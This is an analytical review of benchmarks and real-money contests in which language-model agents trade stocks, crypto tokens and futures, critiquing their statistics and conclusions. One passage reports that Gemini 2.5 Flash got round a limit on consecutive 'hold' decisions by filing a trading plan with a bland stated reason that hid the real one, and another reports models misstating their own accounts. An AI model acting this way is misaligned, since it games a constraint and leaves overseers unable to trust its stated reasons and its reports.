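In tests by Qian, Peng and colleagues, 23 of 80 combinations of agent design and model beat buy-and-hold across four assets. This contradicts their conclusion that LLM agents "consistently outperform simple buy & hold strategies". On Tesla, all 20 combinations earned less than buy-and-hold. Sixteen of the 23 that beat it were on the drug company BioMarin, whose shares fell 6.89%, so an agent could beat buy-and-hold there by not buying the stock.

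Qian, Peng and colleagues also conclude that an agent's design matters more than the model it uses. HedgeFundAgent contributes a lot to that conclusion, because its returns are identical to two decimal places for all five models on every asset. They say its many sub-agents reduce the influence of each model. Identical returns more likely mean that the choice of model had no effect on the trades, or that the same record appears five times. Without HedgeFundAgent, the Tesla return differs by up to 42 points between designs when averaged across models, and by up to 40 points between models when averaged across designs. The comparison is rough, because a range across five models tends to be somewhat wider than one across three designs, but it does not show that the model matters little.

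DeepFund, an earlier live benchmark, was even shorter. Qian, Peng and colleagues note that it covered five US stocks for 24 days, so each agent made only 24 decisions per stock. Over that period, an agent would have needed an annualised Sharpe ratio of about 6.5 to reach a t-statistic of 2.

### From returns to decisions: AI-Trader and AStockArena

The benchmarks above gave every model the same news and data. *AI-Trader* (2025) describes a live benchmark, covering three markets including US stocks, in which agents have to find all their information with tools. No human intervenes at any step. This is closer to how an analyst works, and the tool calls record what the agent looked up. But two models may trade on different information, so their returns reflect skill at both searching and trading.

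Liu and colleagues class AI-Trader as a live test that does not check the decisions behind the returns. AStockArena is also live and does check them. Its 13 models traded ten stocks from the STAR Market, Shanghai's board for technology companies, from 2 March to 30 June 2026. Each model started with 1 million yuan, made decisions three times a day and could put up to half of its account in one stock. The simulator charged a commission of 3 basis points on each trade and a tax of 5 basis points on sales, and filled every valid order immediately at the current price.

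Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest return, 10.84%, and the lowest was −3.59%. Buying and holding equal amounts of the ten stocks returned 1.66%, while the SSE 50, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai, lost 1.87%. Five simple trading rules based on past prices returned between −5.50% and 3.90%.

GPT-5.1 never bought anything, so it returned exactly 0%, which put it ahead of the SSE 50 and every model that lost money. Its place in a ranking by return therefore doesn't show whether it can trade.

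Claude's lead of 9.2 points over buy-and-hold is larger than any in StockBench, but its account could hold just a few volatile stocks. If the difference in returns between such an account and the ten-stock portfolio has a volatility of 20% a year, the standard error of that difference over 82 trading days is about 11 points. Claude was also the best of 13 models, and each model ran only once.

Liu and colleagues checked 1,070 occasions when a model traded. They compared the model's report with its orders and account, and its reasons with the news and company documents available at the time. In 73% of cases, they found at least one problem or could not verify a point. The most common problems were misused sources and missing facts, such as buying a stock for its revenue growth while ignoring large losses in the same document. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest return, but 68.3% of its cases contained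 a problem or a point they could not verify. In 49.0% of its cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong about its own account or made claims about it that they could not verify.

They then replayed the accounts without the trades that had failed a check. Removing trades with poor evidence raised the average return by 8.86 points. More than half of that gain came from making fewer trades, since removing the same number of purchases and sales at random raised the return by about 5.3 points. The remaining difference is within the range that random removal produces. The improvement in the Sharpe ratio, however, was larger than in 97.5% of the random trials, which is some evidence that the flagged trades were worse than the others.

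None of these benchmark papers gives a live result for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. Liu and colleagues tested Astra on ten past decisions, two of which had gaps in the evidence, but ten separate decisions are not a trading record. They also ran GPT-6 Sol, another recent OpenAI model, through the full four months retrospectively. It returned 4.85%, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.02, although they warn that it may have encountered information about those months in training. Removing 41 of its 96 trades because of weak evidence raised the return to 38.28%, so the result depended heavily on those trades.

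## Real-money contests between models: Alpha Arena

Alpha Arena, a series of public contests that the American start-up Nof1 has run since October 2025, gives each model an account with real money, whereas LiveTradeBench and the other live benchmarks used simulated money. In the first contest, six models traded cryptocurrencies for 17 days, and four of them lost between 31% and 63% of their money. In the second, eight models traded contracts on US technology stocks and together lost about a third of their money.

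Trading with real money removes some of the doubts about simulations, because the models paid actual fees and traded at prices that someone accepted. The exchange used in the first contest also records trades publicly, so outsiders can check them. But each account held only $10,000, and each contest lasted about two weeks, which is far too short to separate skill from luck.

### Six models and a leveraged bet

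Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the first contest. Six models traded bitcoin and five other cryptocurrencies on the Hyperliquid exchange, with instructions to make as much profit as possible. Every two to three minutes, each received the same kind of prompt, with recent prices, trading volumes, technical indicators and the state of its account. The prompt contained no news, and the models could not search for any. They also had no record of their earlier decisions, apart from the exit plans for positions they still held.

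The models traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. Traders can hold them long or short, and one side regularly makes small payments to the other, which keeps the contract's price close to the coin's.

Perpetual futures also allow leverage, which means holding a position larger than the deposit behind it. With leverage of 20, the highest Nof1 allowed, a $1,000 deposit supports a $20,000 position. A 1% rise in the price then gains $200, or 20% of the deposit. If the price falls far enough to use up most of the deposit, the exchange closes the position.

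For example, on the morning of 19 October, with about $10,260 in its account, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026 with 20x leverage, a position worth about $67,000. It set a profit target of $111,000 and a stop-loss (a price at which to sell to limit losses) of $106,361, so it stood to gain about $1,840 or lose about $1,030 before fees. Over almost 16 hours, Nof1's program prompted it 443 times for a decision, and it held each time. The position closed automatically when bitcoin reached the target, and the price rise of less than 3% increased the account by about 18%.

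Just before that sale, Claude held three long positions totaling $91,000 in an account worth $12,300. If all three coins had fallen by 1%, the account would have lost about 7.4% of its value.

### The result on closing day

Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* gives the final gains and losses. The last column lists habits that Nof1 observed, partly in trial runs before the contest.

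| Model | Gain or loss | Return | Habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +$2,232 | +22.3% | Largest positions, highest stated confidence |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +$489 | +4.9% | Distant profit targets and stop-losses |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$3,081 | −30.8% | Almost never short |
| Grok 4 | −$4,531 | −45.3% | Few trades, often short |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −$5,671 | −56.7% | Most trades, often short |
| GPT-5 | −$6,267 | −62.7% | Lowest stated confidence, often short |

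Together the six accounts lost 28% of their $60,000.

Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees, while Claude made only 38 trades. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese overview of Alpha Arena, reports that Qwen made 43 trades but paid $1,654 in fees, the most of any model. That is about $38 per trade, compared with less than $6 for Gemini. Since exchanges charge a percentage of each position, Qwen's positions must have been several times larger. Without fees, Qwen would have gained about $3,900, and Gemini would still have lost about $4,300.

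The final ranking depended heavily on the closing date, and an earlier close could have produced a different winner. On 27 October, Qwen and DeepSeek had each roughly doubled their money. By the close a week later, Qwen had lost about 40% of that peak value and DeepSeek nearly half. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* quotes Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, as announcing that Qwen "pulled ahead at the very end". Claude's account was up 23% on 20 October and finished down 31%.

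Even the accounts that doubled were weak evidence of skill. *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) simulated a strategy that traded the same coins at random, with similar leverage and number of trades. About 10% of the time, it did as well as the best model had by mid-contest. If that figure applies to a single account, the chance that at least one of six independent random traders would do so well is about 47%. The true chance is probably somewhat lower, because the models traded the same coins in the same weeks and so their accounts were not fully independent. Ross also found that none of the models had done better than random trading by the end of the contest.

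The large losses aren't strong evidence of bad judgment either. If an account kept the exposure Claude had on 20 October and its coins typically moved by 2% a day, its value would typically move by about 15% a day. Its return over 17 days would have a standard deviation of roughly 60 percentage points. Qwen's gain and GPT-5's loss are within or close to one standard deviation of zero.

### The models' habits and the prompt

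Nof1 acknowledges that one short contest can't identify the best trader and puts more weight on the differences in the models' behaviour. The models received the same prompt but differed in how often they traded, how much they staked and how readily they went short. Nof1 saw similar patterns in several earlier runs, and Azhang compared them to an investing personality.

The instructions may have produced some of these tendencies. In early trials, the models traded so often for such small gains that fees dominated their results. Nof1 responded by requiring exit plans, encouraging fewer and larger positions, introducing leverage, and tying the size of each position to the model's stated confidence. Qwen routinely stated the highest confidence, so that last rule may explain its large positions. Nof1 found no apparent connection between stated confidence and trading performance. Sina also points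 out that the contest can't separate a model's own tendencies from the effect of the risk rules in its prompt.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects in Nof1's trials:

- When the prompt listed prices from newest to oldest, several models read them in the opposite order, even though a note explained the order. They therefore mistook rises for falls.
- When the prompt used "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing, some models became indecisive.
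- When Nof1 limited the number of consecutive "hold" decisions to three, Gemini 2.5 Flash filed a new trading plan, with a bland reason attached, and then went back to holding. Its internal reasoning showed that the limit was the real reason for the new plan.

The models' trading habits also did not always persist. Qwen made 43 trades in the first contest, about 2.5 a day. In one part of the second, it made 1,418 in two weeks, about 100 a day. Trades may not have been counted in exactly the same way both times, but that is unlikely to explain a fortyfold increase. The prompt and the market had both changed, so a firm that chose Qwen because it rarely traded could have faced large unexpected costs.

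### Thirty-two accounts on US technology stocks

Nof1 held the second contest, Season 1.5, from 20 November to 3 December 2025. The student project *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments* lists the entrants: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1, Grok 4, Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen3-Max and xAI's Grok 4.20, which was then unreleased and competed as the "Mystery Model".

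They traded contracts that follow six technology companies, including Tesla and Nvidia, and the Nasdaq-100 index. These are not shares, and Sina notes that their liquidity and settlement differ from those of an ordinary share account. Each model had four accounts of $10,000, each under a different set of rules:

- New Baseline had no special restrictions.
- Monk Mode required strict stop-losses.
- Situational Awareness showed each model its rivals' balances and rankings.
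- Max Leverage let the models use higher leverage.

Only six of the 32 accounts made a profit, according to a May 2026 report in the Indian newspaper Business Standard. All four of Grok 4.20's accounts were profitable, Azhang announced in a post reproduced in ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*. Grok's average gain was 12%, according to the article. GPT-5.1 came second, although its account value was about 11% below the starting amount shortly after the contest, according to the website Aigazine. Qwen and DeepSeek, the two winners of the first contest, were down about 40%.

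Grok did best in Situational Awareness, where it made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt. If an average trade had been worth $5,000 and cost 5 basis points, Qwen would have paid about $3,500 in fees, more than a third of its account, and Grok about $400. The actual trade sizes and fees could be quite different, but such a large difference in the number of trades can decide a two-week contest even if neither model can predict prices. According to Sina, nobody can tell whether Grok traded less because it saw its rivals' rankings or because of the market.

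### Whether Grok's win showed skill

Grok returned 34.59% with Situational Awareness, 3.66% with Monk Mode, 1.93% with Max Leverage and 0.48% with New Baseline, according to Aigazine. The Situational Awareness account earned about 85% of the total gain. The four returns average 10.2%, while Azhang announced 12%, perhaps because the figures come from different times.

Grok's best account gained 34.59% in two weeks, but the results as a whole suggest that luck could easily have produced that gain. The average account lost about 33%, and 6 of 32 made money. A bell curve that fits both facts has a standard deviation of about 37 percentage points. The best of 32 independent draws from that curve would gain about 44% on average, more than Grok's best account did. This calculation is rough because account returns don't follow a bell curve exactly.

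Grok's profits in all four of its accounts look more impressive. If the six profitable results had been spread at random over the 32 accounts, the chance of some model profiting in all four would be about 1 in 300. That figure assumes the four accounts were independent, but they held contracts on the same companies in the same two weeks, and the same model managed them all. If Grok tended to favour the right stocks that fortnight, or to hold smaller positions while the other models lost money, all four accounts would have benefited.

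One two-week result is very little evidence that Grok 4.20 would make money in the next two weeks, but it makes the model a good candidate for a second test, preferably with several accounts under identical rules and a comparison portfolio with the same market exposure.

### Why the models lost, and what was tested

Azhang attributes the losses mainly to the models trading too often, choosing the wrong position sizes and getting the timing wrong. He told Business Standard that LLMs are good at research and at using tools but don't correctly weigh the factors that move a stock, such as analysts' ratings or insider transactions.

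The first contest supports part of this. Fees explain less than a quarter of Gemini's loss, so most of the loss came from the positions themselves. All six models made money on only 25–30% of their trades. At that rate, a model breaks even only if its average gain is 2.3 to 3 times its average loss. On its bitcoin trade, Claude aimed for a gain only 1.8 times the possible loss. Qwen made a profit with a similar share of winning trades, so its average gain must have been much larger than its average loss.

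Azhang thinks models need a sophisticated harness, the program that supplies their data and carries out their orders, "to even give them a chance". Nof1 has a commercial interest in this explanation because it plans to sell tools for ordinary investors to build trading agents. But the first contest's harness did have serious limitations. The models received only numbers, which Azhang says LLMs handle poorly. They could not add to or reduce a position, and had to work from their earlier exit plans without the reasoning behind them. GPT-5, for instance, later had trouble interpreting a phrase in one of its own plans.

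These limitations support the objection that Alpha Arena tested the harness more than the models. Ross calls the format a poor fit and suggests adding news and social-media posts. Jim Moran, who writes the investment blog Flat Circle, argues that the same agents would do better inside a leading hedge fund, where they would have private research and better trade execution.

The objection is a good reason not to conclude that LLMs can't trade, but it doesn't show that a better harness would make them profitable. Wang's agents received the kind of headlines and company information Ross suggests and still showed no skill. Giving every model the same harness also doesn't make the ranking fair, because some models may handle long lists of numbers better than others. To find out how much the harness matters, researchers would have to run the same model with and without the improvements, in the same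 weeks and with many accounts for each version.

Nof1 says it will do some of this. According to Sina, it plans longer contests, comparisons with buy-and-hold and simple momentum strategies, and tests that add news or vary how long a model reasons. Season 2 is also supposed to include web search and Nof1's own model. Nof1 raised $15 million in May 2026, but the season had not started by 27 November, so Alpha Arena has no results for models newer than those of late 2025.

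### Other public contests

Flat Circle compared 11 public contests in which AI models trade. Business Standard reports that every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. Each contest had several models, so at least one would probably make money by luck alone.

The low medians are more informative. If the median model were as likely to gain as to lose, the chance of two or fewer profitable medians in 11 independent contests would be about 3%. The contests weren't independent, however, because many models took part in more than one.

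Leverage can also make the median account lose money without any bad decisions. An account that gains 15% one day and loses 15% the next is down 2.25%. After 16 days of this pattern, it would be down by about 17%. A few very lucky accounts can offset such losses in the average, but not in the median. Trading fees lower both. The count therefore suggests that a typical agent loses money in these contests, but not that its forecasts are worse than chance. It also doesn't show whether the agents beat the market.

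Public contests may also miss the best agents. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that none of the AI trading bots he follows has shown a lasting edge. He expects the first people to build a profitable one to keep quiet about it. That is plausible, but if he is right, the lack of public successes is not evidence for or against private ones.

HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports on Agentic Trader, in which ten newer models traded major currencies, precious metals and a stock index for six weeks from April 2026. Each started with $100,000 and had the same data, tools and leverage settings. The school describes this as live trading but does not say whether the money was real, so the results can't be counted as real-money returns.

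Returns ranged from 9.9% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Plus to −15.1% for DeepSeek V3.2. Kimi K2.5 and ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite also did well, GPT-5.4 roughly broke even, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost a substantial amount. One passage in the announcement describes Kimi's return as the strongest, which contradicts the announcement's own ranking.

DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made more than 1,000 trades, while the three leading models made 500 to 800. Grok-4.1 Fast made only about 200 and was not among the leaders, so trading less did not guarantee success. HKU Business School concludes that models that excel at reasoning or programming are not necessarily the best traders. But over six weeks, an account needs an annualised Sharpe ratio of nearly 6 for its average return to be statistically significantly above zero. Each model also had only one account, so the ranking could easily change in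 a second run. Qwen models finished first both here and in Alpha Arena's first contest, but a Qwen model lost about 40% on technology stocks between the two.

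## Thousands of user-configured agents: DX Terminal Pro and DXAP

In 2026 the DX Research Group, a laboratory that builds experimental markets for AI agents, ran two systems with far more accounts than the 32 in Alpha Arena's larger contest. Users set up the agents in both. In DX Terminal Pro, 3,505 agents traded real money in 12 small crypto tokens for three weeks, and the typical account lost half its value. In DXAP, several hundred agents traded perpetual futures from June to August, mostly with simulated money, and lost money as a group.

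Neither system traded ordinary shares, so the results can't show whether LLMs can pick stocks. But the laboratory recorded what each agent saw, how its owner had set it up and what it did. These records show what drove the agents' choices of what to buy, how much to stake and when to exit, which an agent trading stocks also has to make.

Systems like these are unusual. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a survey of crypto products marketed as investment agents, found that the vast majority do not trade on their own.

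### How the two systems worked

A DX Terminal Pro owner put ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, into a vault, an account on a public blockchain. The owner could withdraw unspent ether at any time, but only the agent could buy or sell tokens. The tokens were memecoins, which have no business behind them and are worth whatever other traders will pay. About every five minutes, a program sent the state of the market and the vault to a model, which had to buy, sell or do nothing. Every agent used the same version of Alibaba's Qwen3.

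*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes how owners steered their agents. Five sliders, each from 1 to 5, set how often to trade, how much risk to take, how large to make each trade, how long to hold and how widely to diversify. Owners could also write a strategy in ordinary language. The program turned the slider settings and any written strategy into a prompt, then checked each order against fixed limits before submitting it.

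DXAP kept the sliders and the written strategies. Its agents traded about 100 contracts listed on Hyperliquid, the exchange used in Alpha Arena's first contest. Most accounts started with $10,000 of simulated money and traded at live prices, while a few users traded real money in positions of $14 to $2,000. The system had 500 to 599 agents, but only 91 to 117 were active at once.

### Why the typical vault lost half its money

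According to *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, a later paper by the same researchers, 16.2% of the vaults in DX Terminal Pro made a profit. The median vault ended with 49.2% of its deposit.

Each swap cost 2.3%, so buying a token and selling it at the same price lost about 4.5%. A vault would have to swap its whole balance about 30 times to lose half of it to fees. Total trading of about $20 million implies fees of roughly $460,000, or $130 per vault. DXRG (2026) announced on the first day that the first 1,500 or so owners had deposited about $4,000 each, so fees probably took only a few percent of the average deposit. A small vault that traded constantly could have lost a much larger share to fees, but for most owners, falling token prices must have caused most of the losses.

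The rules made those falls likely. From the seventh day, the organisers periodically eliminated the token with the lowest market value and used its pool of money to buy the leading token. Holders of the eliminated token received some compensation. Only agents could trade, so one vault's gain had to come from another vault or from money already in the pools. As a group, the vaults could not have profited from trading even if every agent had been an excellent forecaster, so the median loss is a poor measure of the agents' skill.

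Owners withdrew 92% as much ether as they had deposited, even though the median loss was about half. This could happen if large vaults did better than small ones. Suppose nine owners deposit 1 ether each and get back half, while a tenth deposits 10 and gets back 13. Together they withdraw 92% of what they deposited, but the median owner loses 50%. Another possibility is that large owners left much of their ether unspent. The paper does not report returns by vault size, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

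The vaults also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought the same token, FEET, within one hour. The agents did not communicate, but they used the same model and saw the same prices, and every purchase made FEET look more popular to the next agent. Agents also sold in waves. In the largest, they placed 438 orders to sell POOPCOIN, typically less than ten seconds apart.

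### How well the agents followed their owners

Agents with the activity slider set to 5 traded on 16.8% of their turns, compared with 2.8% for those set to 1. The size slider had an even larger effect, raising the typical purchase from about 2% of the available ether to about 95%.

The researchers had revised the prompt 24 times to get the sliders to work. In one test version, they gave each activity level a minimum share of turns on which to do nothing, intending it as a loose guide. The model treated the minimum as a target, and agents at level 5 traded less than those at level 3. Replacing the numbers with comparative wording fixed the problem. Wang's stock agents also followed instructions to hold cash, but imprecisely.

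A sentence's position in the prompt mattered as much as its content. The model mentioned fees in 3% of its reasoning when the sentence about the 2.3% fee was in the eighth paragraph. When the researchers moved the unchanged sentence to the first paragraph, that rose to 74%, and many agents became reluctant to trade at all.

Barton and colleagues also report that owners who gave concrete instructions, such as when to sell, made a profit 4.2 times as often as owners who just asked the agent to outperform. Among 87 owners who used the sliders and strategy settings but never the chat, 41% made a profit. Because this was the best result of any active group, luck may explain some of it, but probably not the whole gap between 41% and 16.2%. However, the comparison was not an experiment, and people who write down when to sell may also choose better strategies or deposit at a better time. The researchers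 do not claim that the controls caused the profits.

### DXAP's losses

DXAP's fee changed twice during the summer, so the researchers recalculated all results at a common rate of 5.5 basis points per trade. At that rate, the agents lost $217,000 between 8 June and 26 July. About a third of the loss came from fees, and the remaining $148,000 came from their positions.

That does not show that the agents' forecasts were worse than chance. In mid-August, about 78% of their new positions were long. If the agents also mostly took long positions in June and July, a fall in crypto prices would have caused losses even if they had chosen contracts at random. The paper does not remove the effect of this market exposure from the agents' returns, as a factor regression would.

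The loss in real trading would probably have been larger. The simulator fills every order at the current price, with no slippage (the difference between the expected price and the price a trader gets). It also leaves out funding, the regular payments between long and short holders, which could have helped or hurt an agent. It lets a losing position run about twice as far as Hyperliquid would before closing it.

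Luck had a large effect on individual results. Groups of agents with identical prompts ended about $3,500 apart. In another check, moving an agent's schedule by 15 minutes turned a loss of $88 into a gain of $21. Agents that did well in one period did no better than the others in the next (rank correlation 0.018), so copying the current leader would not have helped.

### The comparison with retail traders

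In the paper's main comparison, DXAP's agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, while retail traders on Hyperliquid made money on 50%. The comparison covers only the four days up to 15 August, although the paper describes a six-month record. It includes 353 trades by agents and 16,009 by retail traders.

The 9-point gap could easily be due to chance, because trades made in the same few days share the same market and so aren't independent. The researchers found that treating positions as independent makes their own intervals about 2.5 times too narrow. Applying the same correction to the 41% raises its standard error from about 2.6 percentage points to about 6.5. The gap would be highly significant with the smaller error, but it isn't with the larger one.

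The difference is larger when measured by account. Over one week, 15% of 117 active agents made money, compared with 53% of 4,828 retail accounts. However, the agents were more heavily long than the retail traders, whose new positions were about 60% long. Nearly all the agents also ran on the same model, so one bad week could have hurt most of them together.

Another problem is that the retail traders came from a leaderboard, where people who have lost everything or given up are less likely to appear. The paper gives the sample size as 1,961 traders, which doesn't match the 4,828 accounts in the weekly figure. *The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups* (2026) also starts from a Hyperliquid leaderboard but uses it more safely, selecting traders using only information from before the period it studies and keeping those who later fail.

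This selection probably overstates the retail traders' performance, and omitting slippage overstates the agents'. The comparison is fair evidence that the agents had a bad week in August, but it only weakly supports the claim that they trade worse than people do.

### The same leverage in calm and wild markets

The researchers sorted 6,400 closed DXAP positions into six groups by how much the contract's price had moved from hour to hour over the previous day. The agents' median leverage was 5x in every group.

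| Volatility before the trade | Typical hourly move | Median leverage | Median position | Liquidated | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest sixth | 0.31% | 5.0 | $3,500 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| Second | 0.49% | 5.0 | $4,000 | 2.2% | −0.34% |
| Third | 0.70% | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| Fourth | 0.94% | 5.0 | $5,140 | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| Fifth | 1.22% | 5.0 | $5,405 | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| Highest sixth | 1.75% | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

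At 5x leverage, a fall of about 20% wipes out the deposit behind a long position. If hourly moves are independent, a contract in the calmest group typically moves about 1.5% in a day, so a 20% fall is extremely unlikely. A contract in the most volatile group typically moves about 8.6% in a day, so a 20% fall is only a little more than twice the typical move. A careful trader would use less leverage on the volatile contracts, but the agents used the same leverage and slightly larger positions.

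The agents were partly following their owners' instructions. When an owner's written strategy specified a leverage, the agent's choice followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Each step up on the risk slider also raised leverage by about 0.4, while recent volatility had practically no effect.

Adjusting for volatility would have limited the worst losses but would not have made the agents profitable. Among positions that were not liquidated, the median loss was 6.3 times as large in the most volatile group as in the calmest, while volatility was 5.7 times as high. Relative to volatility, the median losses in the two groups were therefore about the same.

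Liquidations, in which the simulator closed a position because its deposit was nearly gone, affected 3.2% of positions but accounted for 74% of gross losses. Agents that followed a momentum strategy with the trading-frequency slider at 5 had 128 of the 205 liquidations. These agents held about 11% of all positions, and roughly 18% of their positions were liquidated, compared with about 1.4% of all the others. Momentum agents with a lower frequency setting had no liquidations in 411 positions.

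The researchers conclude that owners chose this risk when they set up their agents. The link is strong and involved 70 agents, so one reckless owner can't explain it. But owners who chose the most frequent trading may also have asked for more leverage, so moving the slider from 5 to 4 might have prevented fewer liquidations than the figures suggest.

The researchers asked the agents to work out how far the price could move before liquidation, but doing the calculation did not lead them to take smaller positions. The agents stated this distance in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position. Those positions ended in liquidation 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the others, though agents may have mentioned the distance mainly when a trade was already risky.

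### Buying what the screen displayed

DXAP's agents saw a list of nine contracts: the three with the largest gains, the three with the largest losses and the three with the most trading. The agents opened 46.5% of their new positions in these nine, compared with about 9% if they had chosen at random from all the contracts.

That alone doesn't show that the list influenced the agents, since they may have wanted fast-moving contracts anyway. The researchers therefore compared the third-largest gainer, which appeared on the list, with the fourth-largest, which did not. The two usually had similar recent price moves, but agents opened 290 positions in the third-ranked contracts and 160 in the fourth-ranked. After allowing for the decline in interest from one rank to the next, the researchers estimate that appearing on the list made a contract 1.75 times as likely to be chosen, with an uncertainty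 interval from 1.49 to 2.06.

This is the best evidence about cause and effect in either system, because the designers chose the cut-off and it was unrelated to a contract's prospects. It also means that when a benchmark shows an agent only a few stocks or headlines, the results partly reflect the choices of whoever selected them.

The list had a much smaller effect on profits. The researchers estimate that steering agents toward the displayed contracts cost between nothing and $17,000, a small part of the total loss. The agents tended to buy after a rise, whether or not the list prompted them. In the four hours before such a trade, the price had typically moved 1.37% in the trade's direction, but in the four hours after, it moved 0.07% the other way, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

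### Gains reached but not kept

In 43.2% of DXAP's positions, the price moved at least 3% in the agent's favour within 24 hours of the purchase or short sale. Nearly half of these positions still closed at a loss, and only 13.3% kept at least half of their largest gain. The researchers describe this as a failure to take profits.

The first figure is about what chance would predict. Prices that moved purely at random, with the volatilities in the table above, would reach a 3% gain at some point within 24 hours in about 42% of cases. Nobody could have known in advance which moment was the peak. The close match also suggests that the count runs for the full 24 hours, even if the agent got out earlier. The median holding time in the August sample was only about two hours, so many of the "lost" gains may have come after the agent had closed its position.

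A fixed rule that closed each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain did improve on the agents' own exits, raising the average return by 0.39 percentage points per position (uncertainty interval 0.21 to 0.57). About 60% of that improvement came from avoiding liquidations, which lower leverage would also have done. Without the liquidated positions, the improvement was 0.17 points, and real slippage would reduce it further, because a stop-loss often fills at a worse price when the market is falling fast.

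None of the 16 exit rules tested made the agents profitable. The best rule lost an average of 0.10% per position, although its uncertainty interval included a small profit.

### The same decisions given to other models

On 22 July, 86 of DXAP's 91 active agents used Qwen3.7-Plus, and every DX Terminal Pro agent had used an older Qwen model. A stronger model might have done better, so the researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen3.7 models on 416 saved situations that DXAP agents had faced over seven days.

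They scored each decision by its regret, which is how far the result fell short of the best one available with hindsight. If the best trade would have gained 3% and the model's choice gained 0.4%, the regret is 2.6 percentage points. The three models' average regrets were between 2.63 and 2.64 points, and no difference was close to statistically significant.

The models did differ in consistency. In a separate test, the researchers removed the option of doing nothing and gave the models each of 280 situations three times. Claude changed its choice of contract or direction in 35% of situations, and the Qwen models did so in 90–95%. Despite Claude's greater consistency, all three models landed near the middle when the researchers ranked each choice among the available trades by its later result, as random choices would.

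This is evidence that none of the three could predict these contracts from the information DXAP supplied. It doesn't show that they are equally good traders in general, because a test on which no model can beat chance can't separate strong models from weak ones. Seven days is also a short period, and the situations came from agents that mostly ran on Qwen. Claude's answers cost $203.61 and Qwen3.7-Plus's cost $8.25, so the cheaper model was the sensible choice for this job.

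The researchers infer that better results will come from improving the program around the model and from training a model on their own records. Their laboratory builds such programs and owns the records, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The losses it reports are more credible because they make its own products look bad, and the paper also withdraws three of its earlier positive findings. Outsiders can check DX Terminal Pro's trades on the public blockchain, but for DXAP they have only the laboratory's summary statistics.

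## Live stock rankings that beat the index: the Russell 1000 study

Most live tests so far lasted a few weeks, and the agents rarely beat the market. In January 2026, Chen and Pu published a longer test with much better results. From April 2025, a model with web search scored about 1,000 large US stocks before each trading day. The 20 highest-scoring stocks returned about 50% by January 2026, against 26% for the index. This is the strongest evidence that an LLM can pick large-company stocks, although the size of its advantage is much less certain than these returns suggest.

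### A thousand questions before the market opens

The study covers the stocks in the Russell 1000, an index that represents about 93% of the value of the US stock market. Each night, Chen and Pu entered the same prompt for every stock into the web interface of a leading American model, which they do not name. They told the model to forget earlier conversations and act as an expert portfolio manager. The model looked up the last closing price and recent news, then rated the stock from −5 (strong sell) to +5 (strong buy) for each of six periods, from one day to one year. It also gave price targets and earnings forecasts.

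Chen and Pu supplied no headlines or company data. The model chose its own search terms and sources, which included news sites and posts on X.

The researchers collected the answers between one day's close and the next day's opening. The main portfolio buys the 20 stocks with the highest one-day ratings at the opening price, weights them by market value, and holds them until the following opening. CXO Advisory's *GPT-4 as Stock Ranker* describes a similar live test that Pelster and Val ran earlier, in 2023, in which GPT-4 with internet access rated S&P 500 companies for about two months.

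As in other live tests, look-ahead bias is impossible because the next day's price did not exist when the model gave its rating. Nobody can rerun the test, since even a saved copy of the old model would search a web that has since changed. Outsiders can only check the recorded ratings against later prices. Chen and Pu say they keep the data on GitHub and continue to add to it.

### What the highest-rated stocks earned

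The 20 top-ranked stocks had an alpha of 18.4 basis points a day (t = 2.46) in a regression on six factors: market, size, value, profitability, investment and momentum. That would add up to about 46% over a year. The portfolio's Sharpe ratio was 2.43. Larger portfolios had smaller alphas.

| Stocks bought | Alpha per day | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 0.188% | 2.21 |
| Top 20 | 0.184% | 2.46 |
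| Top 50 | 0.158% | 2.34 |
| Top 100 | 0.118% | 2.00 |

Chen and Pu divided the whole index into 50 groups by rating and found that the alpha fell to about zero by ranks 80 to 120. Across all stocks and days, the one-day rating had a correlation of 0.00 with the next day's return. Any skill the model has is limited to the few stocks it rates highest.

That may be why Wang's agents found nothing among 56 large US stocks. Chen and Pu's model could search for its own news and had about 1,000 companies to choose from. The portfolio included only the companies it rated in the top 2%.

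Trading costs would reduce the profit but probably not eliminate it. The gap between buying and selling prices averaged 1.63 basis points for the top 20, less than a tenth of the daily alpha, as Chen and Pu point out. About 57% of the stocks changed each day. If the same share of the money did too, Wang's charge of 5 basis points per order would cost about 5.7 basis points a day, reducing the alpha to 12.7 and its t-statistic to about 1.7. The true turnover could be higher or lower, because the weights of all the other stocks change when a company as large as Nvidia enters or leaves the portfolio.

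### Winners but not losers?

Chen and Pu conclude that the model can pick winners but not losers, since none of the low-rated portfolios had a significantly negative alpha. They suggest that a model searching the web gets a clearer picture of winners because companies publicise good news but delay or disguise bad news, and social media adds noise.

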